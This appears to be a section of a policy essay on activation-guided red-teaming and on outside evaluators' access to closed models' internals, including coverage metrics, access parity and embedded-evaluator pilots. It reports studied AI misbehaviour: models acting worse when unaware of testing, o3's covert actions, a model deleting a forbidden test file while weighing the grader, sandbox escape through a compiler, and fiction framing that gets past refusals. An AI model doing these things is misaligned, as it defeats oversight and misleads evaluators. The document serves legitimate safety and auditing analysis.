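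An open model reading another model's text may miss some patterns altogether. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models to favour a particular animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained other models on the lists. When both models started as the same version of Pythia, 97% of the models trained on the lists favoured the animal more than any control did, and among those the median rise in its probability was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The models were tiny and learned from the text rather than just reading it, so the result only hints at what an open model might overlook as a reader.

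### Lessons from fully open models

Some developers publish their training data and recipes as well as the weights, which lets outsiders investigate why a failure arose. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had done this using the published materials for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Those materials include Dolci, a set of about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Preference training pushes a model towards the preferred replies, including any incidental features they share.

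In the paper behind this work, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder to predict what a model would learn before training it. They grouped related features and related examples, then calculated:

Δ = (average of *u* inside a group of examples) − (average of *u* outside it)

The quantity *u* is how much more a set of features appears in the preferred reply than in the rejected one, and Δ is the difference in average *u* between one kind of prompt and all others. If *u* for features linked to compliance averaged 0.30 on requests framed as fiction and 0.05 on other requests, Δ would be 0.25, and training should make the model more compliant with fictional requests in particular. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on Dolci, predictions of this kind matched the actual changes with an *R*² of 0.9. A related method that made predictions for particular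 kinds of prompt had an *R*² of 0.58.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that preference training made models more willing to answer harmful requests, partly because some preferred replies went along with requests set in fiction. Training also made them keener to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour hardly anyone would think to test for. The trained model also invented more links and praised nonsensical physics, and Goodfire could only partly correct these last two problems.

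Other work supports the finding about refusals. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post on LessWrong, also reports that preference training made Olmo-3-7B less safe. Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe based data attribution*, found that removing suspect training examples cut a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B by 63%. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that many broad behaviours of an Olmo 3 model reappeared even when the training data covered only coding or reasoning. It suggests, as a best guess, that few of these behaviours come from a small number of examples, with refusal as the main exception.

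The open model's results give someone testing a closed model a reason to check whether its refusals hold up when a request is framed as fiction. They can't show whether the closed model has this weakness, because its developer may have used different training data. Results about how well interpretability tools work may not carry over either. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers regenerated the training data for several versions of a test model and found that the new versions were consistently harder to interpret.

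Repeating Goodfire's investigation on a closed model would also require the preference data, checkpoints and training recipes, as well as activations. Goodfire argues that testers should read the data through the model they intend to train, because a different model's reading is only a guess at what the trained one will learn. The same argument counts against relying on an open model to explain a closed model's transcripts.

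### How many features do models share?

All these substitutes work better if open and closed models represent things in similar ways. Some evidence suggests that they can. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four open models from different families, each with about 1 billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but each feature was meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did, and its feature descriptions worked across the models.

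Sharing a dictionary across models could make dictionaries much easier to supply. A tester could add a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for it, and reuse the existing feature descriptions. But that training requires the new model's activations, so the tester would still need access to them. The shared dictionary was also trained in a way that encouraged features to match across models, so the match doesn't show that models naturally have almost identical features.

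Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models. They trained a joint dictionary of features for two models and reserved 5% of the features for each one. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds and has no counterpart in the version of DeepSeek-R1 they used for comparison. Suppressing this feature stopped the refusals, and amplifying it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

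Calling a feature exclusive to one model means only that the other model has no matching direction in its activations, so both models may still be able to use the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that most of the features they flagged as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and that some of the more specific ones appeared in only two of three training runs.

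### A failure that only the closed model has

Suppose GPT-OSS-20B were closed and a tester used DeepSeek-R1 as the surrogate. Suppose also that some rare wording activates the copyright feature by mistake, so the model refuses a harmless request for a recipe. This failure is mild, but a dangerous one could arise the same way.

A search on the surrogate would find the wording only by luck, because DeepSeek-R1 would answer the request normally and its dictionary would have no matching feature for a coverage program to target. Reading transcripts with an open model would work better once the failure had happened, since that model probably has features for copyright and refusal and could flag the strange combination. But it couldn't guide the tester to the failure if the earlier replies all looked ordinary. With the closed model's activations and a good dictionary, the tester might see the feature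 become weakly active before any refusal appeared, and keep altering the prompts that activated it. This is the main advantage access could offer here, though nobody has shown that it works reliably.

An experiment by Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, comes close to this case. They trained a shared dictionary on four open models, then used its features to predict the activations of a fifth model reading the same text. They also trained the fifth model to pursue a hidden objective, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. Whatever the prediction missed was the residual:

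*r* = *h* − *Dz*

Here *h* is the fifth model's activation vector, *z* is the list of shared features and *D* is a table, fitted to the fifth model, that translates the features into that model's activations. The shared features left 59% of the variance unexplained when the fifth model was Mistral and 73% when it was Qwen, compared with 31% to 53% for the models the dictionary was trained on. Wu and Che then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the residual. The planted objective was the second autoencoder's top-ranked feature in all six runs (three random seeds for each of the two models).

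The open models therefore helped to isolate what was unusual about the fifth model, but only because the researchers had *h*, which they needed to compute both *D* and *r*. These objectives, like other planted behaviours, may have been easier to find than natural failures.

| Substitute | What a positive result establishes about the closed model | Why a negative result is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
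| Search on a surrogate | The failure is real, if the closed model's own reply shows it | The surrogate may lack the weakness |
| Transcripts read by an open model | Its replies contain an unusual pattern, of unknown cause | The failure may not have occurred in those transcripts |
| Study of fully open models | Nothing until the tester tries the idea on the closed model | Its training may have been different |

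External testers can use activation-guided methods to find failures in a closed model without access to its internals, by running the search on an open model and confirming the results on the closed one with ordinary prompts. They need access to the closed model's internals to measure its coverage and to show which mechanism produced a reply.

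## How the requirement favours testing by the developer

Activation-guided red-teaming requires recording a model's activations, and normally only the developer of a closed model can do this. The developer therefore either runs the testing itself or decides who else may run it, on which version of the model and for how long.

The requirement gives the developer control over the method, but outsiders could still use it if a developer invited them in, as some have done in pilots with embedded evaluators, or if a law required access. Outsiders already test unreleased models in other ways. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested four models, including a pre-release Claude snapshot, for willingness to sabotage safety research. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage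 by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic based its conclusions partly on its own interpretability work, so METR was reviewing evidence that the developer had chosen and produced.

Developers who control activation-guided red-teaming also don't necessarily use it. In the examples below, developers read or changed internals for purposes other than guiding a coverage search, but they used the same kinds of access. The examples show how much a developer can learn that an ordinary user cannot.

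### Detecting whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which may lead it to behave differently in each. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation and still cause harm after release. If the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, anyone who can read the reasoning will notice, but detecting awareness that the model never puts into words requires access to its internals.

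Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. It used transcripts from automated audits, in which one AI model tests another in simulated scenarios. Anthropic removed the scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It then applied an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes an activation vector in words, just before each of the model's replies, and checked the descriptions for signs that the model was treating the conversation as a test.

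The model showed some form of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, the awareness was only unspoken in 6.5% of turns, only spoken in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Someone who read all of the model's text, including its reasoning, would therefore have found awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed it in 6.5%.

The 6.5% figure is uncertain, partly because Anthropic could not confidently classify another 9.4% of turns. A second tool, a probe built from prompts with and without statements such as "this is a test", was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. But the verbalizer flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns in real coding sessions at Anthropic, so it was not flagging turns indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions that false alarms may be more common in higher-stakes conversations.

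The figure also depends on whether Anthropic counted turns, conversations or whole investigations. About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. More than half of investigations, each of which can include many conversations, contained signs of awareness in the activations, partly because some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test.

### Suppressing awareness of the test

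Anthropic also checked whether its models would behave worse if they did not recognise tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, it derived a direction from pairs of prompts, only one of which indicated a test. It then pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction at every layer during the tests. The push was about a tenth the length of a typical activation vector in the middle layer, which was roughly the strongest push possible before the model began to produce strange output.

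Only one of the four directions Anthropic tried had much effect. It came from contrasting a description of an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one of an AI having a conversation. Suppressing this direction moderately increased misbehaviour in the automated audits, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. In staged tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed.

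The near-zero blackmail rate may be partly because the model still recognised the test. Anthropic used an activation oracle to check for unspoken awareness of being tested, and found that suppression had reduced it but left it fairly common. Anthropic also gives two possible explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may be more likely to cooperate with misuse in the real world than its test results suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppression removed a safeguard that would still work in real use.

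In a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic again found moderate increases in misbehaviour, mainly in cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

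To repeat this work, an external tester would need to read activations, change them at every layer, and have a verbalizer or activation oracle trained for the model.

### The experiment on o3

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by the outside organisation Apollo Research, describes a joint experiment with OpenAI that found a larger effect in the reasoning model o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to its task. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into other transcripts that lacked it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

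The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text. Apollo Research notes that standard black-box access does not allow this. But the experiment was closer to prefilling. It required no access to activations, gradients or weights, and the researchers did not fine-tune the model to get these results.

Developers increasingly control access to prefilling too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company has generally not let external users prefill part of a reply since Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own automated auditor can prefill replies, and in some investigations it also prefills the model's reasoning. An external tester may therefore need special permission even for batched prefilling, which performed well in AuditBench without using model internals.

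### Decisions that change a coverage figure

A developer that measures coverage on its own decides which layers to record, which dictionary and threshold to use, which features count as relevant to safety, when to stop and what to publish. Each decision can change the reported coverage even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a set of prompts activates 90% of the features in a dictionary for an early layer, but 40% in an equally large dictionary for a later layer. A tester could accurately report coverage as 90%, 40% or, for the two combined, 65%. Early layers tend to respond to particular words and later ones to broader meaning, so the 90% might mostly reflect the prompts' varied vocabulary.

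The choice of dictionary determines what the program can count. In one training example, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after Anthropic had told it not to modify test files. On about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer described the model as considering how a grader would react. Anthropic found no sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader, and suspected that its dictionaries were too small to have learned one. A search using such a dictionary could reach 100% coverage without counting this concept, while a larger dictionary might include it and show lower coverage for the same prompts.

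The threshold and the list of relevant features can together have a large effect. Suppose that in the earlier example with three prompts and eight features, the features relevant to safety are theft, legal risk, fiction and chemicals. The prompts activate theft and legal risk strongly, chemicals weakly (0.3), and fiction not at all.

| Threshold | Features counted as relevant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
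| 1 | Theft, legal risk, fiction, chemicals | 2/4, or 50% |
| 0.2 | Theft, legal risk, fiction, chemicals | 3/4, or 75% |
| 0.2 | Theft, legal risk, chemicals | 3/3, or 100% |

Two changes in how the developer counts thus double the coverage without any new prompts. Both could be reasonable, since a low threshold catches weak signs of a concept and someone might honestly think that fiction has little to do with safety. But leaving out fiction would hide an important gap, because fictional framing is a common way to get around refusals.

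Coverage cannot fall as the tester adds prompts, so the result also depends on when the developer stops. If each prompt has an independent chance *p* of activating a feature, the chance that *n* prompts activate it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For features that one prompt in 1,000 activates, expected coverage is 63% after 1,000 prompts and over 99% after 5,000. A developer could therefore reach almost any target by sending enough prompts, even if none of them exposes a failure. Stopping when coverage levels off is also unreliable, because the search may have run out of useful ways to alter its prompts.

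Finally, the developer decides what to publish. It could report the highest of several coverage figures, or leave out the list of features that no prompt activated. Omissions can also have good reasons. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 omits full results from three families of extreme scenarios. Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). But readers could not examine the full results and judge for themselves.

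For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The review found no material misrepresentation but raised reservations about what the draft left out, including two observations related to an incident that an outside partner had reported. Anthropic replied that it could not describe them freely because it needed a third party's approval. External partners can therefore also restrict what a developer publishes.

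Anthropic itself disclosed most of the choices described here, and there is no evidence that it made them to improve its results. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis with a different direction, unit of counting or dictionary. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own metrics instead of only checking those a company has chosen.

### What developers can do better

Developers can test a model while they are training it. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then checked all the environments of this kind, judged that around half either encouraged cheating or made it easy, and temporarily removed those from future training runs. Someone testing only the finished model might have noticed the password guessing but could not have traced it to those tasks.

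Access to earlier checkpoints also lets developers see how a model's features change. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared several checkpoints to find the sparse autoencoder features whose activations had risen or fallen most. It found nothing especially worrying, but the same analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a large rise in evaluation awareness in alignment tests. An external tester would need several checkpoints and a suitable dictionary of features to find such a change.

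The developer's staff know the model's design and can quickly fix a broken recording tool or train another dictionary. They also have more computing power. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations, each of which could include dozens of conversations. External testers often have far less time. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. Keeping activations in-house also avoids the security risks of sharing them.

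These advantages don't ensure that developers find the most important failures. In the September system card, Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations did not. In one incident, a partner gave Fable 5.1 access to a compiler outside the model's sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In one trial out of thousands, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and does not mention any use of activations in its account.

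Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.1's internals was not designed to find behaviours like this. It covered transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Most of these came from an early snapshot of the model, as did all the reported activations. The analysis could help explain a known problem, but it could not find problems in transcripts the monitoring had missed. A developer with full access to internals can therefore still miss failures that an activation-guided search might find.

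Developers may also share assumptions with their testing tools. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that agreement among evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions. In the Mythos 5.1 audit, Claude Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge. Anthropic tests whether its models grade transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, and found a bias of only 0.1 points out of 10 in Mythos 5.1 and no clear bias in Mythos 5. But a judge without this bias can still overlook the same problems as the model it is judging.

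### Access parity

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, proposed a rule called access parity. If a developer uses a particular kind of access in its own evaluations, its external evaluators should receive "functionally equivalent access" unless the developer can demonstrate that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would let them run equally good tests.

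For Mythos Preview, parity would mean giving external evaluators a way to detect unspoken evaluation awareness and suppress it during tests. Anthropic could provide both through a controlled service without handing over the weights. The proposal calls for "steerable" endpoints, versions of the model on which evaluators can suppress evaluation awareness, wherever the developer uses this technique itself. Apollo Research suggests running sensitive tests in isolated environments but leaves the technical details to researchers.

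Access parity would make it harder for a developer to base a safety claim on a method that nobody else can try. It would also let outsiders make different choices from the developer's. But the proposal covers only evaluations for loss of control, so evaluators looking for ordinary harmful replies might not be able to rely on it.

Parity also creates a perverse incentive. A developer has to offer outsiders similar access to activations only if it studies them itself, so some developers could avoid the obligation by doing less interpretability work. Outsiders' access would also depend on the developer's priorities. If the developer has never measured dictionary coverage, evaluators could not use parity to demand a dictionary, even though they might contribute most by trying something the developer had not.

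The proposal partly avoids these problems by also setting a minimum level of access that does not depend on the developer's own methods. This minimum includes the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations. For activation-guided red-teaming, it could matter more than parity, because it would give testers activations even if the developer had never used them. It is less clear whether "relevant tools" would include a dictionary.

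*Frontier AI Auditing* instead makes access proportional to the audit's scope and the level of confidence it is meant to provide. A tester asked to measure coverage would get activations because the task requires them. A tester asked only to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions might not, even if the developer had used activations for the same question. This avoids penalising developers for interpretability work, but someone has to decide what each audit needs. If the developer decides, it keeps much of the control that parity is meant to reduce.

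The exception to parity raises a similar problem, since the proposal does not specify who would judge the developer's evidence that access is unnecessary. Evaluators would also need to know which internal methods the developer used before they could ask for the equivalent. A developer that discloses little could appear to comply while offering evaluators less than it used itself.

Giving external evaluators the same access as the developer would not give them the same time, computing power or skill. A small team that had the activations for three days could not match a developer that had worked with them for months. Sharing access with every qualified evaluator would also increase the security risk, so a developer might reasonably limit it to a few.

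Apollo Research goes further than the evidence supports when it argues that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box evaluation. The effect was large in the o3 experiment, but Anthropic found moderate effects in some tests and almost none in others. A more defensible rule would require deeper access when there are signs that a model recognises tests. But when a model does not say that it recognises a test, those signs may be visible only in its activations, so external testers would need at least enough access to check for them.

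## What external testers are given, by agreement and by law

Access parity is still only a proposal. External testers get what a developer agrees to give them and whatever the law requires, and activations are rarely part of either. Developers became more open in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic brought evaluators from METR into its offices and OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Only Goodfire's agreement clearly covers a model's internals, and the work under it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

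### Access before the autumn of 2026

As of January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that shared more usually did so through one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could also strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published. Some testing periods were very short, such as the few days Mowshowitz reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

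The paper grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" and places the best practice at the time of its writing on the lowest. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, which the paper describes as not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one developer's terms in more detail. By default, testers got models that OpenAI intended to release, and they could get more access if a test required it. The access listed for GPT-5 included early checkpoints, versions without safety mitigations for testers in biology and cybersecurity, and the chain of thought for several organisations, but not activations.

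OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which required testers to get its written approval before publishing. The contracts treated the outputs of any unreleased model and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester who used activations to find a failure in an unreleased model might therefore have been unable to describe the failure or the conditions of the test.

OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than rerun them. It fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them, and outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. It chose a review because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments.

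A developer could offer a similar review of a coverage search, and the reviewers might well notice a badly chosen layer or threshold. But they would be judging records the developer had produced, and could not send their own prompt to see which features it activated.

Access to unreleased models was already improving by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. This went far beyond testing public products, but it gave METR more of the models' text, not access to their activations.

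### The September pledges

Pressure for deeper access grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally long before release. These risks depend heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research concluded that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

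Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment in September 2026. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and OpenAI made commitments under it. Companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge, as summarised in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), does not specify how much of a model these evaluators may see.

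A promise of employee-like access also leaves open whether a tester can record activations. An employee who works on safety policy may have no way to record them, and a tester could receive them through an interface without having an office or company laptop. Employee-like access is more useful for learning how a company makes decisions, which tools it has and which problems its staff worry about. For a coverage search, the agreement needs to specify access to the recording tools and, if the search uses features, to a feature dictionary.

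OpenAI gave more detail on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. It also wants them to test its safeguards with "grey box access", including whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Activation-guided red-teaming would be an obvious method for these tests. But it is unclear whether OpenAI would let testers read activations, since definitions of grey-box access differ on whether it includes them.

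### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR's team employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners at the largest banks.

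This may well include activations. Anthropic's staff have used sparse autoencoders, verbalizers and steering to study their models, so a METR researcher with the same tools could probably do some of this work. However, the published terms do not mention activations, and a risk-assessment team may have different tools from an interpretability team. METR would also have to want to use them. Its first publications after the announcement were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and coverage of a model's features would be of little use in answering that question.

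METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

A developer could reasonably redact the layers recorded and the number of neurons counted, since both fall under the architecture category. Readers of a coverage report would then see a percentage without knowing what it was a percentage of. The tester could still give the threshold, the number of prompts and a list of uncovered features, unless the developer considered those confidential as well.

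For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced for the embedded team. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

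The private access still made a visible difference. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An evaluator that needed the company's approval to publish might have found it harder to report that disagreement.

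### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced the four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes passages from it in which OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

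The table draws on those passages and the announcements by Apollo Research and Transluce. "Not stated" means that these descriptions of the agreement do not specify the point.

| Evaluator | Duration | Models | Activations included? | Who sees the findings | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Not stated | The public, through two reports | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; findings from staff conversations need its attestation or independent proof |
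| Goodfire | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, as part of "model internals" | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings for the public | Not stated |
| METR | Not stated | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Not stated | The public, plus an unredacted version for the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

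Access to a checkpoint does not always include access to its activations. METR can sample checkpoints, which most naturally means sending prompts and collecting replies. It can also examine records of the model's behaviour during training and choose its own searches and experiments within the agreed limits, which should help it find misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. METR could use activations for this too, but nothing in the description indicates that it will have them.

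Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI leaves more room for recording activations. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will look for signs of models subverting the systems meant to align or control them. One claim they will assess is that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Activations would be useful for this, since a model's written output may not include all of its reasoning. OpenAI has promised the tools and computing power needed for independent tests, which could include recording activations. But the published description doesn't mention activations, although Apollo Research included them in the minimum access it proposed in May.

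Transluce is the most explicit about the limits of its access. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. They can read raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents, and can use some of their own tools. Transluce says that external evaluators have not generally had access to this information, but that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

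The agreement lets Transluce request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and how any refusals affected its conclusions. It could therefore test OpenAI's position on internals by asking to record activations, since the public would at least learn of a refusal. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

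Six weeks is about 30 working days, more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum for their two lower access levels. That would probably be enough for a coverage search if a suitable dictionary already existed. Training a new dictionary and checking its labels could take up much of the pilot.

Goodfire's agreement differs from the others in purpose as well as access. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mostly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This could make the models safer, perhaps more directly than an outside report would. But it gives the public little independent evidence, because the published terms do not include a commitment to assess whether the models are safe.

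Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company whose main audience is the developer's own staff is less able to criticise the developer in public. The one evaluator that will clearly work with internals is therefore not acting primarily as an external tester.

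### When a tester can publish a finding

Even if OpenAI gave every evaluator the activations, the publication terms could affect what the public learns from an activation-guided search. Suppose Transluce found that an internal-only model refused to help with a burglary but agreed when the request was part of a story. Transluce could include the failure in the unredacted report for the Safety and Security Committee but could not publish the result. If the same prompt worked on a released model, Transluce could publish that second result, subject to redactions.

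This restriction matters most for failures that OpenAI fixes before release. Users of the released model would benefit from the fixes, but the public would not learn that the failures had existed or that an outside team had found them. The restriction also limits what readers can conclude from a report that finds no failures, because an assessment of released models provides no public evidence about a more capable model that OpenAI's staff already use.

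Under a different restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a dictionary predates the last stage of a model's training, so its labels may be out of date. Apollo Research could ask OpenAI to attest to this. If Apollo Research had activations from the current model, it could also run the dictionary on them and publish evidence of a high reconstruction error, but without them it would depend on the attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

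Access to employees is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She pointed out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

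That is especially true of work on internals, because a researcher who built a dictionary knows which layers gave poor results and which labels look wrong, and the documentation may include little of this. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz's overall judgement seems fair. OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators and useful investigations, but the pilots do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. They do improve on the 2025 contract terms, since evaluators can now explain publicly how the conditions and redactions affected their work. Anthropic's published terms for METR go further, particularly on staff contact and internal tools.

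### What laws and standards require

A developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement, so testers would be in a stronger position if a law gave them access. The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing this. Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

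The phrase "other appropriate technical means" in Article 92 is probably broad enough to cover activations, though the article doesn't name them. An expert appointed to investigate a model's refusals could ask the Commission to request activations from the relevant layers. But the power belongs to the Commission, so a university team or non-profit that wants to run its own coverage search cannot invoke it. This route is also very new, since under the Act's timetable the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026.

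The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about testing. It is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.4 of its safety and security chapter covers evaluation teams' expertise and resources, including their access to the model. That access must be appropriate to the risk and the method, so it can include internal values such as activations when a test depends on them. The case for such access is easy to make for a coverage search, which is impossible without those values.

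Under Appendix 3.5, signatories are to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. They can skip this external testing if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and makes the first judgement about what access is appropriate. It could comply by commissioning a test that needs only prompts and replies, without giving the evaluator access to activations.

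The two American state laws are about disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess that risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can satisfy the law by accurately reporting that outsiders had very little access.

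New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state's law gives external testers a right to access a model's activations. The disclosures could still help testers negotiate, since they make it easier to compare how much access developers provide.

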